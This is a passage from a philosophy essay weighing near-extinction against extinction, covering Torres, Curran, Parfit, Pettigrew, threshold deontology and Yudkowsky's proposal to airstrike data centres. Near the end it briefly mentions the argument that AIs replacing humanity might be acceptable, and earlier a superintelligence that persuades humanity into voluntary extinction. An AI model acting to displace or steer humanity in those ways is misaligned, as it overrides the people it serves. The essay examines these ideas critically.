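A person can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, someone might think that losing future generations would be a real loss, but that their happiness would do nothing to make up for the deaths of people alive now.

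People can find bare survival a poor consolation without relying on any of these ideas. Finneron-Burns doubts that people who worry about existential risk would be satisfied to hear "don't worry, a few happy people survived!"

### Going extinct and being extinct

The idea that only actual people count leads naturally to the equivalence view, which Torres holds with some qualifications. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres 2025) distinguishes going extinct, the process by which people die out, from being extinct, the condition that follows. The difference is much like that between dying and being dead. On the equivalence view, only going extinct can be bad.

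Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph of a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week, plotting how bad the situation is against the number of deaths. If every death adds the same amount, the line rises steadily until everyone is dead. After that, an equivalence theorist draws it flat, while a further-loss theorist draws a sudden jump. The jump might be a few inches for someone who thinks the loss is moderate and miles for someone who agrees with Parfit. Most people who favour extinction also think the deaths are bad, but they draw a drop at the end because they believe a world without people is better.

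Without a jump, C is worse than B by only 820,000 deaths, and the survival-first claim is false. This also changes which dangers deserve the most attention. If B has a 2 percent chance and C has a 1 percent chance, an equivalence theorist has about twice as much reason to prevent B as to prevent C.

Torres still thinks we have very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and argues that we can't properly imagine how bad it would be. The philosopher Günther Anders made this point about nuclear war, and psychologists have found that people's empathy tends to fade as the number of victims grows. Torres suggests breaking large numbers into smaller ones, because a million deaths feel worse when we think of 100,000 deaths ten times in a row. For outcome B, we would have to think of 100,000 deaths almost 82,000 times. Reading out the victims' names at one per second, without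 stopping, would take about 260 years.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who finds the first gap small, but a weaker reason to think the first gap is larger than the second, because people are just as bad at imagining 10<sup>16</sup> missing lives. A further-loss theorist could break that number down in the same way, and the list would be more than a million times longer.

Torres also describes catastrophes that cause extinction as different in kind from others. This fits the equivalence view if the difference lies in what people go through, although it sounds like a further-loss view. In hard times, people comfort one another by saying it isn't the end of the world. If it were, and they knew it, they might feel a despair that other disasters don't cause. Mary Shelley wrote about this in *The Last Man*, a novel whose narrator outlives everyone else in a plague.

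Such despair would add something to the second gap, but probably not much. Only people alive at the time could feel it, so it would make the two gaps equal only if it were about as bad for each of them as losing the rest of their life. Many of the victims in B would also die believing that nobody would survive, and their despair would add to the first gap.

### The last 820,000

The equivalence view implies that killing the last 820,000 people on Earth is no worse, apart from any extra despair, than killing 820,000 more in a war that has already killed four billion. Many people will find this hard to accept, since the first crime would leave nobody alive and the second would leave about half of humanity.

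Handfield gives an argument that makes this easier to believe. We have reason to save the last generation from famine, disease and war, but we would have the same reason if they were not the last. Prolonging the life of the last person on Earth would also prolong the existence of the species, but only as a side effect. Her life would be just as worth prolonging if a million other people were alive.

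This shows that the harm done to the last people doesn't depend on their being last, but not that harm to them is all that matters. If someone burns a book that its owner would value equally whether or not other copies existed, the owner is harmed no more when it is the only copy. Many people would still think the loss greater.

A voluntary extinction avoids the deaths. Torres imagines a superintelligent machine that persuades everyone, with good arguments, to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. An equivalence theorist would have no objection to this, as in Kavka's and Sidgwick's cases. Anyone who thinks such an extinction would be a sad loss, even if not a crime, has given up the equivalence view.

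An equivalence theorist also has to explain why an instant, painless death is bad. Handfield argues that death deprives people of benefits they would have enjoyed, even though they aren't around to notice. A critic can reply that extinction deprives the universe of far more benefits of the same kind. To resist this reply, an equivalence theorist needs something like Roberts's loss distinction thesis, which McMahan would reject.

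### Whose objections count?

Finneron-Burns approaches extinction through contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of right and wrong. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle only because of what it means for individuals, so nobody can object just because the universe would contain less happiness. They also can't pool their objections. A hundred people who would each get a headache have a hundred small objections, rather than one large one.

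Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, quote the argument by which Finneron-Burns excludes people who never exist. In outline, it has four steps:

1. We wrong someone only if we fail to take their interests into account.
2. To test a principle, we look at the burdens that people would bear if everyone followed it.
3. If we follow a principle that lets us not create a certain person, that person never exists and bears no burden.
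4. So nobody can object to a principle on the ground that it would prevent their own existence.

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two, because only these give an individual grounds to object. In B, more than eight billion people could object to losing their lives. In C, another 820,000 could make the same objection, but no one else could.

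Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They draw on Parfit's last paper, in which he argued that coming into existence can be good for someone even if it isn't better for them than never existing. On this view, we can consider the outcome in which the person exists and is glad to be alive, and ask whether we can justify not bringing it about. We don't have to imagine a complaint from someone who never lived. Similarly, our reason not to create a child who would have a wretched life is what that child would suffer.

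The two cases differ in that the wretched child would exist to bear the harm. But if Beard and Kaczmarek are right that people who never exist have claims, the strength of those claims matters. If they were as strong as the claims of existing people, almost everything we do would be wrong, because almost everything we do affects who is conceived. Finneron-Burns raises this problem against philosophers who regard never existing as equivalent to having a neutral life. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid it by allowing that the claims of possible people may differ from those of existing people.

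Granting possible people weaker claims makes little difference to a strict contractualist, though. Strict contractualists compare objections one person at a time, so even a trillion weak objections don't outweigh one person's objection to being killed. To reach something like Parfit's conclusion, we would also have to add possible people's claims together.

People who will exist have a more straightforward complaint. If a disaster wipes out humanity in 2300, the people alive then will lose their lives just as the victims of B would. Their deaths will matter as much as ours, even on a view that ignores everyone who never exists. In B, the survivors' grandchildren may grow up hungry in poisoned cities. If they can object to this, even though different people would have been born without the catastrophe, their objections make B worse compared with A, but they don't make C worse than B, because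 in C the grandchildren are never born.

Contractualism is also a theory about right and wrong acts, not about how good outcomes are. It can explain why a government that chose B would wrong its victims no matter how well the survivors' descendants lived, but it does not determine how large either gap is.

### Can the living repay the dead?

A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now for ten healthy years later. The philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick warned against thinking about a whole society in this way, because when one person suffers so that another can benefit, the sufferer gets nothing in return. Philosophers call this point the separateness of persons. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Emma Curran (2025) explains how it can count against adding up harms. Nobody experiences the sum of many people's small losses, so treating the sum as one great loss means imagining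 a person who suffers it.

This is a strong objection to anyone who says that a bright future would make up for the deaths in B, because that future would benefit other people. But a person can accept the survival-first claim without believing that any future would make up for the deaths. The same 99.99 percent die in B and in C, and nobody compensates them in either. The person only has to think that the further loss in C is even greater.

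We also often judge one loss greater than another without supposing that anyone is compensated. If firefighters can reach either a room with five people or a room with one, most of us think they should save the five. The person they leave behind gains nothing from this, but we can accept that and still think five deaths would have been worse.

If we should never add losses together because nobody suffers the sum, that would also undermine the critics' own case. No one person suffers eight billion deaths, so the critics would need another reason to think that a catastrophe that kills eight billion people is worse than one that kills eight million. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek questioned whether numbers should count at all when we choose whom to save.

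Not everyone who refuses to add harms together agrees with him. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, notes that several philosophers have found other ways to justify saving the greater number. One way is to match each person in the smaller group with one person in the larger group. If we can save either eight billion people or eight million, this leaves 7,992,000,000 people unmatched, and their claims are the reason to save the larger group.

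Pairing gives the right answer about whom to save, but it doesn't measure how much worse the larger catastrophe is. The answer would be the same if the larger group had only one extra person. So someone who refuses to add deaths together can say that B is worse than a war that kills eight million people, but not that it is a thousand times worse. Critics who want to say that billions of deaths are an enormous loss need some way of adding them.

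### A train, a lever and a man on the track

Limited aggregation allows us to add up harms to different people in some cases but not others. Curran explains its appeal with a case in which an unconscious man is lying on a railway track and a bystander can stop an approaching train by pulling a lever, which will make all the passengers late. It seems clear that she must pull it, however many passengers there are. Yet if we add up the inconvenience to enough passengers, it might outweigh the man's life.

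In other cases, adding people's claims together seems right, such as when we can save either one person from death or ten people from quadriplegia. On most versions of limited aggregation, smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if they are "relevant" to it, meaning strong enough in comparison.

Curran draws a test of relevance from the work of the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller harm is relevant to a greater one only if you would be allowed to refuse to suffer the smaller harm yourself to save someone else from the greater. For example, you may refuse to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to be late for work.

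This doesn't immediately help critics of Parfit, because a whole life is a much greater benefit than arriving on time. If missing out on 80 good years counts as a loss the way dying does, it could easily be as serious as losing the 40 years that a typical victim of B has left. We could then add up the missing lives even under limited aggregation. Critics have to show either that never existing gives a person a much weaker claim than dying does, or that our actions are very unlikely to affect whether future people flourish.

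### Arthur and the hundred million

Curran's main argument, which concerns likelihood, is that future people's claims on us are usually weak because we have so little control over the distant future. She grants that these are the same kind of claims that people alive today have on us, and she assumes that our choices don't change how many people will exist.

Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, imagines that 100 million people each have a 0.005 percent chance of developing a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk for all of them. Arthur already has the disease, and we are 99.999 percent confident that an expensive treatment would cure him. We can afford to treat Arthur or the group, but not both.

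Expected value clearly favors the pill, which saves 100,000,000 × 0.00005 = 5,000 lives on average, while the treatment saves one. But we can assess people's claims in two other ways. One is *ex ante*, where we ask how much each option improves each person's prospects before we know the outcome. The other is *ex post*, where we ask what claims people would have once we knew who had lost, and discount each claim by how unlikely our help is to make the difference.

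Comparing people's claims by what they stand to lose beforehand can give a different answer from comparing them by results. In a smaller example, Curran imagines five doses of medicine that could either cure Bernard, who will otherwise almost certainly die, or protect five other people, exactly one of whom will otherwise fall fatally ill. Beforehand, Bernard has much more at stake than any of the five, who each face a one-in-five risk. Judged by results, the claims are equal, because somebody will die either way.

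In Arthur's case, it also matters whether the 100 million people face separate risks or a single shared one. If the risks are separate, about 5,000 people will die without the pill, almost certainly between 4,700 and 5,300. If the risk is shared, there is a 99.995 percent chance that nobody will die and a 0.005 percent chance that everyone will. The average is 5,000 deaths in both cases, but if the risk is shared, the actual number cannot be 5,000.

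| How we assess the claims | Arthur | The 100 million | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | About 1 | 5,000 | The 100 million |
| Prospects of each person beforehand | Almost 100 percentage points better | 0.005 points better | Arthur |
| Results, if the risks are separate | One near-certain death | About 5,000 near-certain deaths | The 100 million |
| Results, if everyone shares one risk | One near-certain death | 100 million possible deaths, each discounted by 99.995 percent | Arthur |

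Because extinction is a shared risk, Curran concludes that Arthur's claim takes priority whether we look at prospects or results. A strict contractualist compares Arthur's claim with each of the others separately, and it is about 20,000 times as strong as any of them.

Under limited aggregation, the 100 million small claims might still add up, so Curran has to show that they aren't relevant. She imagines a man named Harry who sees a child choking across a dangerous road. If he crosses, there is a tiny chance that a car will hit and kill him. Most of us think he has to cross anyway. If so, a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a near-certain one.

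She also asks what we could say to Arthur if we let him die. If the risks are separate, we can tell him that thousands of others would have died, but if the risk is shared, we have to admit that almost certainly nobody else would have.

One objection is that Curran discounts the claims too early. We could first decide that one death is relevant to another, then add up all 100 million deaths, and only then discount the total, which would again give us 5,000 deaths. Curran replies that this order would have absurd results in other cases. Suppose a new flight path would save many travellers time, but with a tiny chance that a plane would fall on the one inhabitant of a remote island. If we compared his death with the travellers' convenience before discounting for that chance, their convenience could never count, and we would have to ban the flights.

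### Large risks and volcanoes

People who worry about extinction often believe that the risk is much greater than 0.005 percent. Curran answers that the strength of a claim depends on how much we can reduce the risk, not on how large it was to begin with. But some programmes might reduce it substantially. Suppose governments could remove a 1 percent chance that everyone now alive will die in one catastrophe. Each person's prospects would improve 200 times as much as in the case of the pill. Many of us would say that nobody has to run a one-in-a-hundred risk of death to save a stranger, so these claims might well be relevant to Arthur's. Added together, they would equal the claims of 82 million people facing certain death, without counting anyone who isn't yet alive.

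A single donor can reduce the risk by much less than a million donors acting together. The single donor might therefore have to help Arthur, even though the million should fund the programme. Curran acknowledges that judging actions by their results can give a different verdict on a set of actions than on each action in it.

Curran uses this to answer a different objection, about ordinary disasters. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. An engineering project would protect the city, but the same money could save one patient, Donald. This case has the same structure as Arthur's case with a shared risk, so it seems that the government would have to leave the city at risk. Curran agrees that this would be very hard to accept.

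Curran first replies that a government can justify a programme of protection as a whole. If it protected 10,000 cities from independent risks of this size, there would be a better than 99 percent chance that at least one volcano would erupt, so the programme would almost certainly save lives. She admits the difficulty that useless projects could go unnoticed in a successful programme. She also doubts that anyone could combine enough projects against far-future catastrophes to be similarly confident of success.

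Her other reply is that evacuation plans and strong buildings reliably save lives when disaster strikes. The longer the period we consider, the more likely they are to be needed, whereas our influence on the distant future doesn't become any more reliable. This is a real difference, but it doesn't separate ordinary disasters from all threats of extinction. A system that could deflect any large asteroid would also work reliably when needed, and we would also be more likely to need it over a longer period.

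Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, finds that anti-aggregative views can also conflict with longtermism when a project would reliably give many future people a small benefit each. Curran's example is speeding up human progress by five years. Even if we were confident of doing this, each person might gain so little that their claims would lose to the claim of someone dying now.

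Curran doesn't treat any of this as a refutation of longtermism. It may instead show that something is wrong with limits on adding. She finds it hard to give up either the judgement that we must stop the train or the one that we may protect people from catastrophes, and suggests that perhaps no consistent theory allows both.

### Which claims do the objections defeat?

Curran's conclusions are about what we ought to do. She accepts, for the sake of argument, that running the man over might lead to the better outcome, but holds that it would still be wrong. Similarly, someone can agree that extinction would be far worse than B and still think we should save Arthur rather than slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

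Limits on adding would threaten the survival-first claim more if they applied to value itself. On such a view, no amount of lateness is as bad as a death, and a critic of Parfit could likewise say that a death is worse than any number of people never coming into existence. The table separates this view from the others.

| Objection | Survival-only claim | Survival-first claim |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is bad only because of suffering and early death | False | False |
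| People who never exist can't object to our choices | Unacceptable as a guide to action | Left open |
| Later lives don't compensate the dead | False | Can still be true |
| Tiny changes in prospects don't add up against a near-certain death | Unacceptable as a guide to action | Can still be true |
| No number of missing lives is as bad as a death | False | False |

All of these objections count against the survival-only claim, because they give weight to the people who die. To refute the survival-first claim as well, a critic has to argue that missing future lives don't make an outcome worse, or that no number of them could be as bad as the deaths of existing people.

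Curran sets aside limits on how value adds up, partly because she finds them implausible. A critic who holds that no number of missing lives is as bad as one death must also hold that a childless extinction, in which everyone lives out a full life, would be less bad than a single early death. An equivalence theorist has to agree, since on that view the childless extinction isn't bad at all. Critics who can't believe this could say instead that missing lives do add up, but so slowly that all of them together are still less bad than 8.2 billion deaths. They would then be disagreeing with Parfit about how much future lives count and how many there will be, and they could be wrong if the future is long enough.

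## Could mass death be better than no catastrophe, and may anyone accept it as a price?

On the total view, a good enough future can outweigh any number of deaths, so outcome B must sometimes rank above outcome A. Pettigrew's figures show how easily this can happen. His billion-year future contains 10<sup>19</sup> life-years, and a catastrophe followed by a certain recovery in a thousand years loses at most 10<sup>13</sup> of them. Now suppose humanity also faces a later danger that could end nearly all of that future. Let its probability be p if the catastrophe is avoided and q if it happens. The expected values are then:

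- A: (1 − p) × 10<sup>19</sup>
- B: (1 − q) × 10<sup>19</sup> − 10<sup>13</sup>

B is better if (p − q) × 10<sup>19</sup> is greater than 10<sup>13</sup>, that is, if the catastrophe lowers the later risk by more than one in a million. Lowering it from 10 percent to 9.9998 percent would be enough.

The victims themselves would lose about 328 billion of the 10<sup>13</sup> life-years, and cutting the later risk by one in 30 million would offset that part of the loss. Permanently improving the quality of life by one part in a million would offset the full 10<sup>13</sup>.

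This is the calculation behind the survival-first claim, applied to a different pair of outcomes. If a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is as bad as B, then removing a slightly larger risk is worth accepting B. The argument doesn't require the total view either. Anyone who ranks gambles by expected value and thinks the second gap is k times the first will rank the catastrophe above no catastrophe once it lowers the later risk of extinction by more than 1/(k + 1). If the second gap is nine times the first, that means a cut of more than ten percentage points.

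### Would near-extinction make humanity safer?

A catastrophe might frighten survivors into caution, or they might lose dangerous technology for centuries. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligent AI could reduce the total risk by giving people more time to work out how to make it safe. But 820,000 survivors trying to grow enough food would probably not spend that time working on AI safety.

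Delay may also fail to reduce the danger. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016), by Patrick Kaczmarek, uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, grows with the time people are exposed to it. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as inventing a dangerous technology, and depends on how people make it. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, so running twice as fast or setting out a thousand years later doesn't halve the danger.

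Survivors would also have to repeat steps that humanity has already taken safely. Suppose a new technology carries a 10 percent risk of extinction in A. In B, the survivors' descendants face the same technology, but they first have to go through the nuclear age again, with a 5 percent risk of extinction. Their total risk is 14.5 percent. To match A, they would have to handle the new technology well enough to cut its risk to about 5 percent.

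The world they inherited might also be more dangerous. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a war that wrecked the nuclear powers could disrupt international cooperation and undo some fortunate features of modern democracy. It could also release biological weapons while weakening the defences against them. McAleese lists war among things that could increase the risk from AI.

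The reversal also requires a much larger drop in later risk if recovery is uncertain. Suppose the later risk in A is one in six, which is Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100. If the survivors in B have a 90 percent chance of recovering, B is better only if its later risk is below 7.4 percent. If their chance is 83 percent or less, B is worse even if the recovered civilisation is perfectly safe.

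Finally, the one-in-a-million threshold depends on humanity having a vast potential future. The table varies how long humanity could last, while keeping Pettigrew's population of 10 billion and the loss of 10<sup>13</sup> life-years.

| Length of the future | Life-years at stake | Cut in later risk needed for B to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in a million |
| 1 million years | 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.1 percentage points |
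| 10,000 years | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10 percentage points |
| 1,000 years | 10<sup>13</sup> | No cut is large enough |

In Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20 percent per century and recovery takes ten centuries, the catastrophe would be better than no catastrophe only if it permanently cut the risk to below about 9 percent per century.

These doubts make a reversal unlikely, but the calculation is still disturbing. Nobody can estimate extinction risk to the nearest millionth, and Kaczmarek admits that we are "problematically clueless" about how particular measures affect the far future. On Pettigrew's figures, B could be much better than A or vastly worse, and more than eight billion deaths would hardly affect which of these is true. Many people will think that no correct theory could let those deaths matter so little to the ranking.

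A believer in the total view can at least say that B would be a terrible way to make humanity safer. Belfield thinks good policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 percent. One percent of a one-in-six risk is more than 1,600 times the cut the reversal requires, and arms control doesn't kill anyone. Even if B ranks above A, A with better treaties would almost certainly rank above both.

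### A smaller, happier humanity

The average view can also rank B higher, but only if the people who come later are better off. The victims' shortened lives still count towards the average, so their deaths in themselves lower it.

Later people in B might not have to be much better off for B to be better than A. In the main example used to compare theories, each later life is worth 80 units, where one unit is a good year. On the average view, B becomes better than A if each later life in B is better by about 0.04 units, or two weeks of good life. On the total view, each would have to be better by about ten months, because B also has to make up for the 100 billion people who are never born.

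The two views can also rank A and B in opposite orders. Suppose the survivors build a smaller civilisation, so that only 1,000 billion people live after the disaster instead of 10,000 billion, but each has 90 units of wellbeing because there is more land and less crowding. The average over all of history is then 83.3 units in B, compared with 79.4 in A. B is therefore better on the average view, but much worse on the total view, because it contains less than an eighth as much wellbeing as A.

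On a narrow person-affecting view, there is almost no chance that mass death would be better than no catastrophe. Each of the 820,000 survivors would have to gain about 400,000 good years to match what the dead lose.

### From a better outcome to a permitted act

Even if B were better than A, it wouldn't follow that anyone may bring B about. In *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance, imagines someone saying that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder. Philosophers who discuss the value of outcomes wouldn't take this as a reason to murder old people. In policy debates, though, listeners often hear a ranking as a recommendation, so Ngo advises speakers to say when it isn't one.

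A constraint on killing is a moral rule that forbids some killings even when they would lead to a better outcome. For example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. Most people agree that five deaths are worse than one, but that the surgeon still mustn't kill the patient. Many also think it is worse to kill people than to let them die, and worse to aim at their deaths than to cause them as a foreseen side effect. A government that bombs a laboratory, knowing that its owner may retaliate against cities, isn't aiming at the deaths of the people who live there, but it still needs a very strong justification for risking them.

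An absolute constraint against killing the innocent would forbid killing one person even to save everyone else on Earth. Threshold deontology is the view that constraints hold until the harm at stake is great enough, after which breaking them is permissible or even required. The usual objection is that any threshold looks arbitrary. If killing one person to save 1,000 is permissible, it is hard to explain why killing one to save 999 would be murder.

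When the future at stake is astronomically large, even a rule that seems strict can also permit mass killing. Suppose killing is allowed only if it prevents at least 1,000 times as much harm as it does. This rule would stop the surgeon, but it would let a government kill more than eight billion people to cut the risk of extinction by slightly more than one in 30,000. Those deaths, 99.99 percent of humanity, would take 328 billion life-years from the victims, and 1,000 times that is only about one 30,000th of the life-years in Pettigrew's future.

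A threshold deontologist can avoid this by counting only people who are alive now. Extinction would then take no more than the same 328 billion or so life-years, so killing nearly everyone could never prevent a loss 1,000 times as large as the one it causes. A threshold deontologist could also require the benefit to be almost certain, much as Curran does when she weighs small reductions in risk against a near-certain death. With either change, the size of the distant future cannot make killing permissible, even if it affects which outcome is best.

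What would otherwise happen to the victims also matters. Killing them takes about 40 years of life from each if A is still possible, but only a week if everyone would otherwise die next week. Many people who would never allow a government to choose B over A might therefore allow it to choose B over C, if it really knew C was coming.

### A lunatic in Germany

In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023), Torres recounts a hypothetical case by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. The CIA tells the American president that somewhere in Germany a lunatic is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström fears that a president who took Bostrom's calculations literally might kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

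Germany has about 84 million people. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, so if only present people count, the attack causes about 10,000 times as much harm as it prevents. If Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives also count, the lunatic threatens 10 billion expected lives, and the attack prevents more than 100 times as much harm as it causes.

Someone who decides by expected value could still reject the attack, since a nuclear war in the middle of Europe would surely raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. That is the right answer, but the reasoning is fragile because it makes the Germans' lives depend on an estimate of how other nuclear powers would react.

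In a passage that appears in a discussion of *Is existential risk a useless category?*, Häggström says it is hard to find a flaw in the reasoning behind Bostrom's conclusion, but he is uneasy at the thought of politicians using it as a literal guide to policy. He has also objected that Torres cites his work in a way that misleadingly suggests he opposes longtermism.

Belfield answers that the charge of justifying mass murder is a classic objection to consequentialism in general, and that longtermists don't have to be consequentialists. He adds that other moral views can also require terrible acts in extreme cases, which is true of threshold deontology. But most theories require such acts only in far-fetched examples. If 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million risk is enough to create such a case, and governments face risks of that size all the time.

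### What rule-consequentialism would give up

Rule-consequentialists judge acts by whether they follow certain rules, and choose those rules for their consequences. In the philosopher Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted it. Those consequences include the burden of teaching the code. One of Hooker's rules requires people to prevent disasters, but he thinks the burden of getting everyone to accept a very demanding version limits how much the rule can require.

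Kaczmarek argues that this limit fails for existential risk. If there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, lowering the risk by one in 100,000 saves an expected 100 billion of them. That could outweigh an enormous burden of teaching the rule, so the rule might demand almost any sacrifice.

He doesn't think this would make life worse, though, because removing lasting global harms such as hunger also improves humanity's chances of survival. In his example, the risk of nuclear war can be reduced directly, by sending inspectors to Iran's nuclear facilities, or indirectly, by sending aid to the poorest Iranians. Aid helps the people who receive it and may also make the region more stable. Institutions would work out the priorities, so individuals would only have to learn a general rule about reducing existential risk.

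The reassurance holds only if feeding people happens to protect humanity at least as well as building bunkers or monitoring everyone's laboratories. Otherwise, the rule would require bunkers and surveillance. Greaves raised a related worry with Kaczmarek, that faster development might bring dangerous technologies sooner. He answered that these technologies pose step risks, which come from the transition to them whenever it happens, and that a world without hunger would be better prepared for that transition.

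His paper is about what people must give up rather than whom they may kill, but rule-consequentialism also has a fairly good answer to the second question. A rule that let governments kill billions whenever they calculated that this would reduce extinction risk would be dangerous. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of wrongly reaching that conclusion, the chance of at least one such mistake within a century would be 59 percent. Governments that knew of the rule would also have reason to strike one another first. A code that firmly banned such killing would be much safer, even if breaking the ban would be best in some rare case.

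### Singer's warning

Singer credits Torres with the point that a focus on extinction can seem to justify almost anything. He cites Lenin and Stalin, who used the communist future Marx envisaged to justify their crimes, and the Nazis, who used the goal of a thousand-year Reich to justify extermination and enslavement. Singer doesn't suggest that anyone now concerned with the long term would condone atrocities, but he points out that Marx didn't foresee terror in his name either.

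Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this argument proves too much. The young Singer would hardly have given up his concern for billions of suffering farm animals if someone had told him it might one day justify violence against people. They also pointed out that a dangerous idea can be true. Both points are fair, but neither removes the danger, which is greater when the stakes are practically unlimited. The number of animals limits the violence an activist could justify to save them, but a future of 10<sup>19</sup> life-years can outweigh any crime that anyone is able to commit.

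Singer recommends reducing extinction risk by means that also help people now and in the near future, such as relieving poverty and improving education. One reader thought it extremely unlikely that these measures would reduce the risk as much as work aimed directly at it. Kaczmarek's argument gives Singer some support, but it shows only that reducing poverty would lower the risk, not that it would do so as much as direct work.

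People who worry about extinction have their own reasons to accept constraints. Ngo lists several reasons someone might refuse to start a war even if they thought it better than the alternative:

- They may believe it is simply wrong to start wars.
- Endorsing one war may make other, unjustified wars more likely.
- People may have given them power only because they trusted them not to use it that way.
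- Others may disagree about the facts or the values, and if everyone acted alone on their own view, all of them could end up worse off.

Only the belief that starting wars is wrong is clearly independent of results. A utilitarian could accept the other beliefs as rules of thumb, but might abandon them when the stakes seemed high enough and the evidence clear, which is when people are most likely to deceive themselves.

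### How many deaths to prevent dangerous AI?

In a March 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems. He expected superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone built it under anything like current conditions. He wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange.

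Three days later, according to Truthdig, someone on social media asked Yudkowsky how many people were "allowed to die to prevent AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. He replied that there should be enough survivors in close contact to reproduce, "with room to spare", and that they should have "a sustainable food supply". As long as they did, he wrote, humanity still had "a chance of reaching the stars someday".

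He later deleted the reply because he worried that people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike. In explaining the *TIME* article, he wrote that he had proposed conventional airstrikes, and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He wanted governments to accept the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after losing a data centre. He thought they should announce this policy in advance, because uncertainty about what would provoke a war can help start one.

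Torres read the reply as a willingness to let almost everyone die so that the survivors' descendants might one day reach the stars. To show how extreme this is, Torres subtracted 40,000, a cautious estimate of a viable population, from the 8,054,000,000 people then alive. Torres also asked why it matters that the first strike is conventional if it leads to a nuclear war that kills everyone else. Torres again criticised Yudkowsky in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, October 2025) for supporting military action that risks killing billions.

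The criticism about the stars leaves out the alternative Yudkowsky was considering. He was comparing B with C, because he believed everyone would die if somebody built the AI. Someone who cares nothing for space or future generations can still think it better for 40,000 people to survive than for nobody to. The reply doesn't imply that he would choose mass death over a world in which nobody built the AI or went to war.

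But much depends on how certain extinction is. Suppose we can choose either B for certain or a gamble in which either everyone dies or there is no catastrophe. The table shows how high the risk of extinction must be for B to have the higher expected value.

| What counts | B is better if the risk of extinction is above |
|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | 99.99% |
| Life-years, if recovery is certain | 0.0001% |
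| Life-years, if recovery has a 90% chance | 10% |
| Life-years, if recovery has a 50% chance | 50% |

People who count only present deaths would need Yudkowsky's near-certainty to agree with him. But if they also counted the whole future Pettigrew describes and trusted the survivors to recover, they could accept eight billion deaths to avoid an extinction risk that most experts would consider negligible. This conclusion is more alarming than the reply itself because it doesn't depend on an unusual belief about AI. Other critics accept that nuclear devastation would be better than certain extinction, but deny that anyone can justifiably be certain that AI would kill everyone.

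The proposed policy is easier to defend than the reply, because bombing a data centre would create only a risk of nuclear war. If the bombing carried a 5 percent chance of a war that killed nearly everyone, but removed a 50 percent chance of extinction, it would save lives on average, even counting only people alive today. Defenders also note that nuclear powers already threaten devastation to avoid defeat, but a government can make that threat hoping never to carry it out, which is different from deciding that the devastation would be worth it.

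Yudkowsky also distinguishes lawful force by states, such as enforcing a treaty, from violence by people acting on their own, and he again calls the difference important in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026). Torres thinks he gives mixed messages and quotes his answer when asked whether he would have supported bombing a laboratory in Wuhan in 2019. Yudkowsky, who thought it about 50 percent likely that the laboratory had caused the pandemic, said he probably would if he could do it secretly, though he could think of better uses for a time machine. The distinction limits who may use force, but not how many deaths a lawful government may risk.

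### Risking extinction to save people now alive

The dispute over delaying AI involves the opposite trade. Some people want to develop advanced AI quickly because it might cure diseases and ageing in time to save many people now alive. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of the world's population. If AI could save them all, and only people now alive counted, a year's delay would be worth it only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

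Opponents answer that extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths. If each of the 60 million would otherwise have lived for another thousand years, their deaths would mean the loss of 60 billion life-years. On Pettigrew's figures, reducing the risk of extinction by one in 170 million would be worth as much. So even if the two sides agreed about every fact, they could disagree by a factor of more than a million about how much a year's delay must reduce that risk to be justified.

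Opponents also warn that a society that accepted a 1 percent risk of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century. This is a good argument against accepting the risk every year, but a society might need to accept it only once. People who care only about those alive today may also favour delaying AI if they think it is likely to kill them.

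The appeal to the long future has its own difficulties. McAleese points out that advanced AI could reduce other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it could raise the total risk if those dangers are large enough. Some defenders of rapid development argue that AIs that replaced humanity might build a flourishing civilisation. On the total view, human extinction would then be much less bad than an asteroid strike that left the Earth lifeless. Anyone who relies on this argument needs some reason to think the AIs would be conscious and have good lives. Someone who values humanity for its own sake can reject the argument even if both are true.

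### Who would be in the shelter?

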